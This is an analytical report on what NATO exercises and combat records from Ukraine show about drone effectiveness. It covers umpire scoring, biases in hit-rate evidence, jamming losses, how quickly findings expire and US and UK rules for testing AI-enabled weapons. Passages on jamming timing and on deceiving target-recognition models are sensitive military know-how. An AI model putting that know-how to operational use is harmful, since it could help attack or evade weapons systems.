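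Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Drone Warfare Shows Two Battalions Could Be Wiped Out* that Hanniotti's unit flew more than 30 drones over less than four square miles. That is about three drones per square kilometre, fewer than is typical at the front, but Hanniotti still found the troops had nowhere to hide. Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal of the Estonian Defence Forces said the aim was to create friction and overload the soldiers as soon as possible. An organiser with that aim will pick a hard scenario, which makes sense for training but doesn't give a typical loss rate.

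A year later, 15 soldiers from Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps played the enemy at Aurora 26, a Swedish-led exercise with forces from 11 other countries. The Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* interviewed two of the pilots. On the island of Gotland they took part in an attack on an airfield, a defence against a mechanised assault and a special forces mission. Only six flew at a time, in one reconnaissance team and one FPV team. (The article dates the Estonian exercise to February, so a reader could easily mistake Hedgehog for two separate events.)

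During the mechanised assault, the Ukrainians spotted and "destroyed" vehicles well before they reached the line of contact, losing count somewhere past 30. An FPV pilot with the call sign Kozache said that there was no point continuing once half the vehicles were gone, but that the organisers wanted the troops to work out what had gone wrong and try again. One Leopard 2 crew fired a machine gun at the reconnaissance drone above their tank.

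The defenders at Aurora also used electronic warfare, trying to jam and locate the drones. When the Ukrainians scored a hit on a jammer, the defenders switched it off. Kozache reported no technical problems and said the team never needed the fibre-optic drones it had brought. This is encouraging, but neither pilot gave the jammers' power or distance. Armies also tend to restrict jamming in peacetime because it can disrupt civilian radio and aircraft, so the Swedish jamming may have been much weaker than Russia's.

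### How umpires scored Combined Resolve

The best-documented exercise on land is Combined Resolve, which ran from 9 April to 10 May 2026 at Hohenfels in Germany. More than 3,800 people took part, according to Korabelov.info, which cites the US Army. About 3,500 were American, mostly from the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, according to *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise* (Gökmen, 2026). Ukraine's 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis, reinforced the permanent opposing force at Hohenfels. Nemesis crews had also flown at Hedgehog.

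In August the Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians had wiped out the brigade. Heavy vehicles raised dust that revealed their position to reconnaissance drones, and bombers and FPV drones then attacked. The Ukrainians "eliminated" American vehicles so quickly that the vehicles had to return as fresh formations to keep the exercise going, according to Meduza's *WSJ* (2026).

Such exercises rarely use live ammunition, so umpires need another way to decide when a drone has destroyed a vehicle. Ifeng's *一支美国装甲旅，被乌克兰无人机“全歼”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's article, explains that an umpire could rule a vehicle destroyed once a drone hovered over it or came within a set distance. *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany* describes much the same rule in English. This gives Ifeng's account of the rule some support, which is useful because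 Ifeng seems to have gotten another detail wrong. It says the umpires sent the Ukrainian drone units back into the fight, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game* and Meduza both report that the units sent back were American.

The rule gives a drone full credit for arriving. In combat it would still have to hit the vehicle, and the hit would have to disable it. If umpires credit N kills, a fraction h of the arriving drones would really have hit, and a fraction k of those hits would have disabled the vehicle, the expected number of real losses is

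real losses = N × h × k

The hover rule in effect sets h and k to 1, which assumes that every arriving drone hits and every hit disables the vehicle. If instead 70% of arriving drones hit and half of those hits disabled the vehicle, twenty credited kills would represent seven real ones. Both percentages are invented. CSIS's success rate for strikes without autonomous guidance can't replace them because it includes drones that never reach the target, which the umpires had already excluded.

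The Ukrainians could have made up the difference with more drones. At the same rates, 20 real losses would take about 57 arrivals. But a real FPV drone destroys itself when it attacks, whereas an exercise drone could make a close pass and then fly on to the next vehicle with the same battery, unless the rules forbid it. The number of kills is therefore hard to interpret without the number of drones used, which nobody has published for Combined Resolve.

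In tests of autonomous terminal guidance, the distance from the target at which an umpire credits a kill matters more than the number of kills. If the umpire credits a kill at 300 metres, roughly the edge of a portable Russian jammer's zone, the drone never has to cross that zone or hold a lock on a moving vehicle. If the distance is five metres, the drone has to cross almost the whole zone and hold the lock until just before impact. None of the published accounts gives the distance.

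Returning vehicles to play also inflates the count. If a company has 14 vehicles and the umpires revive each one twice, the drones can score up to 42 kills against it. "Eliminated" then doesn't mean the whole brigade was out of action at once. A better measure would divide the kills by the total number of times vehicles entered the fight.

The rules could understate the effect of drones too. An umpire may not notice a small drone among trees, and a pilot who has to hover gives soldiers longer to shoot than one who dives. Crews that return to play also carry on unaffected, when a real strike would have left them dead, wounded or badly shaken. Some scoring errors therefore overstate the effect and others understate it, and without the umpires' records there is no way to tell which are larger. The result doesn't support a precise loss rate, but even a large scoring error could hardly turn such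 a one-sided result into an American victory.

### Did the American troops improve?

Ifeng reports that the American troops repeated scenarios and did better as they became more skilled at dispersal, concealment and electronic warfare. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, called the change "remarkable", according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare*. Neither account gives the troops' losses before and after they improved.

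In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*, Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the brigade's companies, describes the changes. His company's ten-day event began on 22 April and took place in an area of 14 by 27 kilometres. Ukrainian drones were already overhead as his Bradley fighting vehicles came through the only gate, an advantage a real enemy would not usually have.

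Watson writes that within hours his soldiers had spread out, improved their concealment and hidden Bradleys under heavy trees. They also left the roads, where they expected the Ukrainians to be waiting, and drove through steep gullies. The enemy still found them, partly with scouts on the ground, and the company lost vehicles. Watson disputes the Journal's word "drubbing". He wants to defend his soldiers, but he was present at the exercise and acknowledges the losses.

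Watson also reports that the skies cleared of drones when his troops manoeuvred against the operators. By contrast, Hanniotti said NATO units never reached his operators at Hedgehog. If Watson is right, some of the improvement came from attacking the operators rather than defeating the drones.

On the sixth day the Ukrainians changed sides and began helping the Americans attack. This makes the brigade's improvement hard to interpret, because the enemy no longer had its best drone crews. Practice in the same terrain would also have helped the brigade. The fairest comparison would be between the first and fifth days, when the Ukrainians were still playing the enemy.

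No account separates the effect of electronic warfare from that of trees and dispersal. Meduza reports that the brigade had standard electronic-warfare and counter-drone systems, while Watson writes that his company lacked the counter-drone equipment it wanted. Both can be true if the standard equipment was poor or scarce. A US Army photograph by Boyle (2026), in *Combined Resolve 26-07 Unmanned aerial vehicles neutralization*, shows soldiers from the brigade on a drone-detection task on 24 April, so the brigade had at least some counter-drone equipment. Ifeng reports that brigades with the newest equipment and tactics did much better in similar exercises. That suggests that equipment helps, though those brigades had probably also trained differently.

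Nets and trees mainly affected the person watching the video. A method that hides a Bradley from a Ukrainian pilot may not hide it from a trained model, so a tester would need to separate the effects on people from the effects on models.

By late summer, Ukrainians at Hohenfels had moved into an advisory role. About a dozen joined Saber Junction, a US exercise in August and September, and worked alongside the 173rd Airborne Brigade. Roughly half of the brigade's engagements with the opposing force began with drone contact, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026). That figure shows how common drones had become in the exercise, but it doesn't measure how often they hit their targets. Exercises based on Ukrainian experience don't always have a Ukrainian opponent. In another Hohenfels drill that August, based on lessons from Ukraine, an American airborne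 unit played the enemy for Polish special forces, according to ABC News' *US coaches Polish forces in a drone-focused drill* (2026).

### REPMUS and the race to see first

REPMUS is a yearly exercise with uncrewed craft off southern Portugal. Ukraine joined the enemy side alongside Sweden in 2024, according to Janes. In September 2025, its navy led that side for the first time, with American, British, Spanish and other units under its command. Defense News' *Ukraine navy, a battle-tested force, plays enemy in NATO drone drill* (2025) lists 61 aerial drones, 57 uncrewed boats and one ground vehicle in the enemy force.

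The result became public in March 2026, when a Ukrainian participant told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that the enemy side had won all five scenarios, which included the defence of ports and convoys. In one, the attackers hit a frigate so many times that it would have sunk in a real battle. "They didn't even see our weapons," the participant said, as quoted by Kovalchuk (2026) in *How Ukraine "sank" NATO frigate with drones during military exercises*. Five minutes after the attack, the defenders reportedly asked in a group chat whether it was still coming.

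The scoring rule was generous to both sides because a naval drone didn't have to hit its target and the ship's crew didn't have to stop the drone. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Magura V7 Maritime Drones “Sink” NATO Frigate During Exercises*, a drone attacking a ship's radar won if it locked onto the radar before the ship detected the drone. If the crew photographed the drone first, it counted as intercepted.

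The score therefore measures which side saw the other first, a useful result that video can establish more reliably than an umpire's guess about an explosion. The score doesn't establish that the frigate would have sunk, because guns or jammers might have stopped some boats after the lock, although the crew couldn't have aimed a gun at a boat it hadn't seen.

NATO's spokesperson confirmed Ukraine's role and called it a milestone, but the claim of five victories comes from the participant. Captain Valter de Bulha Almeida, who led the defending side, was more interested in tactics than in who won. *Ukraine shares lessons learned at NATO unmanned exercises*, by Rozouvan, Dee and White, reports that he wanted to record the exercise so that the actions could be reproduced. Such a recording would be much more useful to a test centre than the score, provided it includes the boats' routes, speeds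 and detection times.

The exercise was larger in 2026, with more than 3,700 participants and 300 uncrewed systems (NATO, 2026). Nordic, Baltic and Ukrainian forces played the enemy. In one scenario, they sent more than 60 uncrewed boats and aerial drones against a Portuguese frigate with up to 30 uncrewed escorts. They used the aerial drones only to find the frigate and guide the boats towards it (Willett, 2026, *REPMUS 26*). The organisers did not discuss the outcome at the time. Ukrainian crews also played on the allied side that year (BlackSeaNews, *Українська UFORCE задіяла 11 морських безекіпажних катерів та 8 БпЛА*), so a result for "the Ukrainians" would no longer necessarily be a result for the enemy side.

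### Latvia's scripted enemy and a contest in Germany

In August 2026 Ukrainian experts from JATEC helped run the opposing side at the third event in NATO's LCI-X series of counter-drone experiments. The event was part of Exercise Baltic Trust, which NCIA, NATO's communications agency, organised with Latvia's armed forces from 3 to 14 August. The experts adjusted the drones' flight parameters beforehand. During the event they supervised the opposing crews and made sure they kept strictly to their flight plans, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *JATEC’s Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones*.

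At Combined Resolve, by contrast, the opposing force was free to choose its own actions. Colonel Michael Ziegelhofer, who commanded the American brigade there, praised its opponents as "a living, breathing, thinking enemy" in DVIDS's *Training to Win at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center*. A scripted enemy lets testers compare two sensors fairly, because both face the same flight. But if a pilot notices that a sensor loses drones behind a certain row of trees, the pilot can't leave the scripted route to exploit it. Testers need both kinds of event, ideally with free play first, so that the script can include whatever the crews discover.

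The Latvian event tested whether several counter-drone teams could work as one network and send data to NATO's command systems. Baltic Trust also gave soldiers some of the equipment that had done best in an earlier compatibility test. Unmanned Airspace's *BlackTalon C-UAS tested at NATO layered air defence exercise* reports that military operators used four systems in an operational role, including one by the company SPX. No detection or interception rates appear to be public. Attendance is also uncertain, since Ukraine's ministry counts more than 1,000 participants and Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian, NATO troops collaborate on C-UAS battlefield tactics in Exercise Baltic Trust* gives about 650.

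Drone Crucible, held in Germany in November 2026, is separate from the LCI-X events, which NATO also calls "Crucibles". Teams from the United States, Germany, Latvia, Britain and Ukraine competed over three days. h.ua's *Британська команда стала чемпіоном Drone Crucible у Німеччині* (2026) describes three tasks. The teams had to find a target more than two kilometres away, identify it, strike it and assess the damage; fly drones through narrow openings into two-storey buildings; and bring three drones onto one target with as little time as possible between them.

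Five British marines won, and the Ukrainians came second. A different team won each task, so the ranking was probably close. Each country had only one small team, so the ranking is weak evidence of national skill, but it is consistent with the idea that Ukraine's lopsided victories elsewhere had more to do with unprepared opponents than with flying that others couldn't match. The published accounts don't mention anyone jamming the competitors or trying to deceive them. The operators gave comments on their drones directly to the developers, according to InternetUA's *Українські військові взяли участь у міжнародних навчаннях Drone Crucible* (2026), and these may be more useful to engineers than the ranking.

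### Was an AI-enabled system ever the target?

In most of these exercises, the opposing force attacked a brigade, a convoy or a frigate. No public account of an exercise with Ukrainian participation describes an opposing force that tried to make a trained model fail, though three cases come close.

At REPMUS 2025, the organisers jammed the exercise's own drones between five and six every afternoon to test them in combat-like conditions, Defense News reports. The exercise was dedicated to autonomous naval systems, so some of the drones may well have carried trained models. But the article doesn't name any system that was jammed or give any results. The fixed hour also let crews prepare for the jamming, which they couldn't do in combat.

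The LCI-X events come closer in purpose. NATO's call for participants in the second event, in June 2026, describes a campaign to evaluate counter-drone, AI and connectivity technologies. If a counter-drone system uses a trained model to tell a drone from a bird, a Ukrainian-designed flight path tests that model. NATO has not published which systems used such a model, how often they were wrong, or whether the opposing crews tried decoys as well as realistic routes. Latvia's Ministry of Defence reported that more such tests followed in Latvia in October (*Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments*, 2026).

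NATO had also run its first formal campaign of testing, evaluation, verification and validation for drones and counter-drone systems in Latvia, from 9 to 13 March 2026. Ukrainian government representatives took part alongside industry and soldiers, according to Defence Blog's *NATO tests drone interception systems in Latvia*. A test is a more natural place than a training exercise to attack software deliberately, but the article does not mention Ukrainians playing the enemy there.

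At Hedgehog, the Ukrainians playing the enemy used DELTA, an AI-enabled system, to help identify targets. The attacking troops could have set out decoys or disguised their vehicles and then checked how DELTA identified them, but according to participants, they hadn't even hidden their tents.

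## How far can the evidence be trusted and applied elsewhere?

No exercise with Ukrainian participants is known to have deliberately attacked a trained model, so testers still have to rely mostly on accounts of the war to learn how these systems fail. Those accounts have several weaknesses, but a tester can often correct for a weakness after working out whether it makes the reported figures too high or too low.

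### Which attacks leave a record

Suppose a unit flies 100 sorties and hits its target in 40 of them. Video survives of all 40 hits but of only 10 of the 60 misses. Anyone who collects the footage will count 40 hits in 50 videos, or 80%, which is double the true rate. If h is the true hit rate, and a and b are the shares of hits and misses that leave a recording, then

apparent hit rate = ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

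A second unit with the same recording habits that hit 20% of the time would seem to hit 60%. The footage therefore exaggerates both units' hit rates and makes the first unit look only a third more successful than the second, when its true hit rate is twice as high.

Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Defense One's *US shouldn't learn the wrong lessons about Ukraine’s drones, expert says* (2024), warned that even the least successful units will probably show their best strikes. He had also heard from the crew of a Bradley fighting vehicle that Russian FPV drones had hit more than 20 times. A video of any one of those hits could have looked like a kill. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Ukrainian analysts think drones have destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggest, because Russian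 crews recover and repair many damaged guns.

With autonomous terminal guidance, the bias can go in the opposite direction. The software is most useful when the video link fails, but then nobody records the hit unless a second drone is watching. In Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, Robert Brovdi, commander of the drone regiment Madiar's Birds, put the effectiveness of both sides' FPV drones at 20 to 40%. He counted only drones that struck the target and whose impact was recorded. By that rule, a guided drone that hit a truck would count as a failure if nobody recorded the impact.

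Counting launches instead of videos gives a more reliable success rate. Jajcay, who volunteered on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, did this in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). In 43% of the team's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and its warhead exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions that headquarters requested but the team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. That implies roughly 43 to 115 refusals for every 100 sorties flown. Records that begin at take-off omit all of these refusals, including those caused by jamming. Jajcay doesn't give the total number of sorties, so the margin of error is unknown.

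Ukraine's official data solves only part of this problem. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine had verified battlefield data for the first time. Army Technology explains that the military reviews video of drone attacks and uses the results to guide purchases. These reviews can expose invented hits, but they can't reveal misses that nobody filmed. The scoring system may also change what crews attempt. DroneXL (2026) reports that longer-range strikes were to earn higher coefficients. A later fall in the hit rate could therefore reflect harder missions rather than better Russian jamming.

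### What brought the drone down

A drone pilot who loses the picture or the controls often can't tell why. Jajcay describes several possible causes: an enemy jammer, a Ukrainian jammer, another drone on the same channel, a faulty radio part, and a hill or building that blocks the signal as the drone descends. These can look much the same to the pilot. Jajcay still assigned causes to many of his team's failures.

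| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit, and the warhead exploded | 43% |
| Hit, but the warhead failed | About 10% |
| Enemy jamming | 31% |
| Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | About 10% |

The last row assumes that the categories don't overlap. Its ten per cent has to cover dead batteries, missed targets, and crashes into trees and power lines. That seems low, because Jajcay writes that even experienced operators routinely miss or crash. The team may have blamed jamming for some losses that had other causes. A quarter of the drones also had a fault that kept them from taking off.

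Bronk and Watling agree in *Mass Precision Strike* that electronic warfare caused most losses of small drones on both sides. But they found from interviews in July 2023 that each side's own jamming caused a significant proportion of these losses, whereas in Jajcay's log friendly jamming caused only about one in eleven of the losses to jamming. His team was usually warned and stayed on the ground, so friendly jamming that might otherwise have led to lost drones led to refused missions instead.

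The log also gives a rough idea of how much a jam-proof link could help. Of the sorties that enemy jamming didn't stop, 62% succeeded (43 of every 69). If the jammed drones would otherwise have done as well as the rest, immunity to enemy jamming would have raised the team's success rate from 43% to 62%. That is still below the 70 to 80% that CSIS reported for guided drones. But if hits count as successes even when the warhead fails, the 62% becomes 77%, which is within CSIS's range. Testers can't tell whether the two sets of results conflict unless they know which definition CSIS's interviewees used.

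To tell jamming from a broken receiver, an investigator needs the drone's log and an independent recording of the radio spectrum from the same place and time. The recording helps because a jammer raises interference for every receiver nearby, while a broken receiver affects only one drone. On a test range, the organisers can also fly identical drones with the jammer on and off, in random order. The difference in results is a direct estimate of the effect of jamming.

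### Who gains from the number

The commander of a Russian counter-drone unit told the newspaper Izvestia that only 10 of every 100 Ukrainian FPV drones reach their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. This is close to the 10 to 20% that CSIS's Ukrainian and American interviewees gave for drones without autonomous navigation. The match is less reassuring than agreement between enemies usually is, because a low figure makes the Russian unit look effective and gives companies that sell guidance software a weak baseline to beat.

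The choice of pilots can change the baseline just as much. Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* quotes an analyst who put the success rate of the best FPV pilots at 70 to 80% and that of mid-level pilots at 40 to 50%. He is apparently the same Typhoon analyst who described how his unit investigates lost links. At those rates, the best pilots would already match CSIS's figure for guided drones. A company could therefore truthfully report a large gain over novices even if its system did no better than experts.

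Users with nothing to sell can be much less enthusiastic. An experienced drone commander told Watling in August 2025 that pilots with a working video feed would never choose "pixel lock", the basic kind of terminal guidance, because it causes "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. The exceptions were objects with regular outlines, such as air-defence systems, other drones and antennas. This conflicts with CSIS less than it seems to, because the commander was comparing pixel lock with a working link, and the software is meant for when the link fails. A fair trial would measure performance separately with a working link and with a failed one.

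Sceptics have interests too. In March 2026 the chief executive of Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, attributes such attitudes to an industry that prizes costly, high-end programmes. He is a former Ukrainian defence minister, so he isn't neutral either. Evidence generally deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of whoever provides it, as when a manufacturer hands over records of failed flights.

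### What secrecy hides, and what it might distort

Watling left out the names of the units he studied and the specific numbers behind their equipment plans, to protect current and future operations. Because the omission is open, it leaves a gap but doesn't mislead anyone. Selectively released material, such as drone videos from the war, is harder to handle. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security described these videos as part of an information war in which each side tries to weaken the other's will to fight, as Panella (2023) reports in *The world is watching the war in Ukraine through drones*.

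Ukraine could also gain by misleading Russia about technical matters. A unit that had found a radio channel free of jamming would have good reason to keep complaining about jamming, as would a unit whose software missed striped trucks to claim that it never missed them. This is an inference from Ukraine's incentives, as no public case shows it planting a false test result.

An army's purchases and continued use of equipment are harder to fake than its officers' statements to reporters. The Ukrainian National Guard's large-scale move to fibre-optic drones is decent evidence that jamming was disrupting its radio-controlled ones, though it doesn't show the loss rate. To establish that rate, an outsider with security clearance would have to examine the raw records and publish the method without the sensitive values.

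### How quickly a finding expires

Bronk and Watling give the most detailed estimate of the pace of adaptation. They estimate that in mid-2023 a new drone control or navigation system worked best for about two weeks, then became less effective over the next four. Six to 12 weeks after the system was introduced, the enemy had gathered enough data to start jamming or spoofing it effectively along the whole front. Near a specialised Russian jammer, this typically took about two weeks.

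NATO's process is slower even at its fastest. JALLC's quickest analyses take about six weeks, and one cycle of NATO's LCI-X counter-drone tests takes about 13. If analysts started work on the day a new system appeared, the test cycle would end 19 weeks later, at least seven weeks after the enemy had learned to jam the system. With a nine-month analysis, the total would be about a year. Neither total includes the time needed to clear secret material or Ukraine's deliberate delay in releasing images.

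Bronk and Watling's estimate of six to 12 weeks is itself old now, though RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute, published a guest commentary in 2026 that still relied on it. Newer estimates are less precise. Zagorodnyuk writes of innovation cycles lasting months, weeks or in some cases days, while CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites analysts who put the cycle at "just a few weeks". Bronk and Watling expected AI-assisted signal analysis to shorten the time towards two weeks.

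All these estimates concern drones in general or their radio and navigation systems. There is no published estimate of how long a recognition model stays effective before new camouflage defeats it, or how long that camouflage then works. Both periods could be longer than for a radio link, because someone has to repaint the vehicles or retrain the model.

Some weapons become less effective over the years. The share of successful hits by GMLRS, a guided rocket that uses satellite and inertial navigation, fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–24 and often to about 8% in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports these figures, which Ukraine's armed forces gave to RUSI researchers. A planner who used the 2022 figure in 2025 would often have expected almost nine times as many hits as occurred. The figures also don't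 separate rockets that Russia shot down from those that jamming sent off course.

Testers should record when someone observed an effect as well as when the report came out, and repeat a test after the enemy changes its equipment.

### Did drones freeze the front?

Even a recent and accurate finding may not apply to another war. The Daily Wire reports that some US officers argue that drones are so deadly in Ukraine because the front hardly moves, and that tanks and other armour would regain their importance in a war of manoeuvre. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, by contrast, argues that the front hardly moves because drones have halted manoeuvre for now, according to Euromaidan Press.

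Zagorodnyuk writes that drones detect movement quickly and concentrations of troops attract immediate strikes, so an attacking force usually takes losses before it meets the enemy's ground units. Controlling the air at higher altitudes doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because aircraft can't easily suppress thousands of small drones flying close to the ground.

The order of events partly supports the US officers. By Watling's account, Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed before Ukraine greatly expanded its drone force in 2024, so factors other than today's mass of attack drones must have helped to stop it. These probably included mines, artillery and prepared positions. But Zaluzhnyi could still be right about the present, since drones may be holding in place a front that other weapons first stopped.

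Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern axis alone in May 2023, but only 23 within 70 km of the front line between 1 and 24 August 2025. This could mean that Russia withdrew its tanks because of drones, or that it was making few attacks that needed them.

The Institute for the Study of War says the combination of drones, older crewed weapons, artillery and deep defences makes large-scale manoeuvre "extremely difficult, but not impossible". In a report of 25 May 2026, the institute denied that the war was a stalemate and noted that Ukraine had resumed mechanised manoeuvre on a limited scale, according to NTD's *Character of War Shifting in Favor of Ukraine, Think Tank Says*.

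Watling studied Ukrainian units that isolate and weaken a sector for several days before sending in armour. Officers put losses in successful attacks of this kind at 5 to 10%, against up to 50% in failed assaults that didn't use these methods. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because it compares successful attacks with failed ones. The figures also come from only two commanders, as Watling acknowledges.

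The useful part of the dispute for testers is how movement affects drone crews. FPV pilots have to stay still while they fly, reconnaissance teams bring up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, and most FPV kills occur within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions. A fast advance might overrun such crews before they could set up again. The American brigade at Combined Resolve manoeuvred and still lost, but the scoring rules favoured the drones. An exercise could test the officers' argument by using the same crews, drones and scoring rules in a static phase and a moving one.

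### Other places and other enemies

A hit rate is hard to apply elsewhere because it combines several stages of an attack. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) gives each stage its own probability and multiplies them. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that in Ukraine 60% of drones get through the jamming, 80% of those find the target and 90% of those hit it, for an overall rate of 43%. In an Arctic trial without jamming, 95% might keep their radio link, but only 50% of those find the target in snow and fog, and 90% of those hit it. The overall rate would again be 43%, but better radios would help in Ukraine and do almost nothing in the Arctic.

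The article's values are notional, and it treats countermeasures as mostly fixed. It assumes an FPV drone has a 50% chance of disabling an armoured vehicle that has no drone defences, and a 19% chance against a well-equipped enemy. (One sentence says "almost two" in five for the second case, but the calculations use 19%.) In a bad campaign, disabling 450 vehicles would take about 3,200 FPV drones or 1,000 loitering munitions. The FPV drones would cost less than a tenth as much. An army with depots behind it might choose the drones, but marines on a remote Pacific island might not be able to bring that many.

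Climate and darkness also matter. Cold, icing and fog impair ordinary FPV drones, and few of the ones Jajcay saw had night vision. Winter nights last about 14 hours in Ukraine and much longer in the far north. On busy parts of the Ukrainian front, up to a dozen teams compete for a handful of radio frequencies. A small allied force would probably have fewer such clashes, so its jamming losses could be lower even against the same Russian equipment.

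How relevant Ukrainian evidence is to an ally depends on which enemy that ally expects to fight. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that Russia has the best counter-drone capabilities in the world. A drone that works against them has passed a hard test, but another opponent might jam different frequencies or use unfamiliar camouflage. Watling doubts that even NATO forces preparing to fight Russia in 2028 should simply copy Ukrainian units that were defending a long front in 2025.

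Conditions also vary widely within Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* points out that a unit in a quiet sector may find small drones highly effective while one facing dense jamming finds them fragile, and both can be right. One of its interviewees objects that a Slovak representative, apparently Jajcay, drew wrong conclusions because he had served in an ad hoc group outside the army's normal system for coordinating fire. Serving outside that system could explain why commanders so often sent his team against targets that other weapons had already hit, but it has less bearing on his count of jammed drones.

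### Grading an item of evidence

Intelligence analysts commonly grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of what it reports. A tester could extend this to four grades.

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | First-hand, with nothing to gain from the result | First-hand with an interest, or independent but second-hand | Unnamed, or second-hand with an interest |
| Measurement | Counts every attempt and records why each one failed | Counts attempts, but with gaps in numbers or causes | An estimate or selected footage |
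| Date | Observed in the past three months | Observed in the past year | Older |
| Similarity | Same system and similar conditions | Same kind of guidance | Different guidance or very different conditions |

The three-month limit comes from Bronk and Watling's upper figure of 12 weeks. It suits jamming frequencies and software versions but is too strict for findings that follow from physics. A tester preparing to examine the HX-2 in December 2026 might grade some of the evidence like this:

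| Evidence | Source | Measurement | Date | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay's sortie log | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| CSIS's 70–80% success rate | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Dutch camouflage experiment | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| HX-2 results in Lithuania | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |

Averaging the grades would hide which criterion the evidence is weak on, and that determines what to do next. Poor measurement can be addressed with a controlled trial, and an old date with a newer observation. The Dutch experiment scores well on everything except similarity, so the obvious next step is to repeat it with the HX-2's own software and video from its camera.

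A tester should also demand better grades for evidence used to skip a test than for evidence used to add one. Schuyler Moore's remark about tyres on aircraft wings came with no error rate and is more than two years old, but it is enough to justify adding a trial, because tyres are cheap and the trial could reveal a serious weakness. A manufacturer's claim that its drone has already survived Russian jamming should have four good grades before a tester agrees to skip the jamming runs.

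## What should a realistic threat portrayal now contain?

Evidence from Ukraine is useful to testers only if it changes what a system faces on the range. American and British rules already call for realistic threats, misleading inputs and retesting, but each test team has to choose the jammers, disguises and tactics.

### What official guidance requires

The most detailed public rules are American. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) governs operational tests, in which trained troops use a system in realistic combat conditions, and live-fire tests, which examine how well it survives attack and how much damage it does. Testers must use the latest intelligence and reproduce the threats the system is likely to meet during its service life, including radio interference. They must also consider threats the enemy doesn't have yet.

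Under the instruction, a manufacturer's staff may take part in an operational test only to the extent that they would support the system in real operations. Helsing could bring its engineers to an American operational test, as it did to the exercise in Lithuania, only if the army also planned to have them at the front.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules for testing AI-enabled systems. Testers must keep a set of data that developers never see, with some examples that resemble the training data and some that don't. Live-fire tests must include "evasion", which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, so striping a truck to fool a target detector would qualify. The manual covers supervised learning, the usual way to train a target detector, but leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures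 for them mature.

The rule that the independent data must use "pre-existing scenarios", such as those from defence planning, may work against realism. Such scenarios probably did not include tyres on a bomber's wings before Russia used them that way, though the requirement for unfamiliar examples allows testing to include such tricks.

The Pentagon also has guidebooks for developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still improving a design. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (US Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February 2025, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (US Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September.

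British policy takes a similar approach. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires teams to define the conditions an AI system is designed for, test it at the edges of those conditions, and show that it behaves safely beyond them. Their security analysis must cover misleading inputs that cause a wrong output. If the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous system, the team must also identify how military use differs and test for any loss of performance. That rule could matter for drones with software developed for civilian customers.

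NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 is much less specific. In it, NATO aims for an alliance-wide approach to testing AI, using centres affiliated with the DIANA accelerator, and expects them to test under varied conditions. The strategy doesn't list any threats, and the part headed "Minimising adversarial interference" discusses disinformation and elections but not attacks on a weapon's sensors.

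The strategy doesn't mention Ukraine, and neither do the American and British requirements described above. This isn't very surprising, because general rules have to apply to any enemy, and testers normally get the details from classified intelligence. In the UK Ministry of Defence's June 2026 letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, British defence leaders did cite Ukraine, but as a reason to adopt AI faster. They also promised a regularly updated assessment of adversaries' AI, which could help testers if it covers how those adversaries attack others' AI.

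### Jamming from take-off, and several attacks at once

Russian jammers along the front line have cut drones' links soon after launch, so satellite navigation and radio links should be jammed or unreliable from take-off in most test runs.

The timing of jamming makes a large difference. A small sensor error that puts an inertial position estimate off by 1.8 km after ten minutes of jamming adds only about 18 metres if the jamming starts in the last minute. A drone with a poor backup could therefore pass a test with late jamming but miss by more than a kilometre if jammed from the start.

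The portrayal should also include friendly jammers and other drones on the same channels, since both have brought down Ukrainian drones. But some test runs need clear signals for comparison, or testers could blame the jammers for ordinary faults like those of the HX-2.

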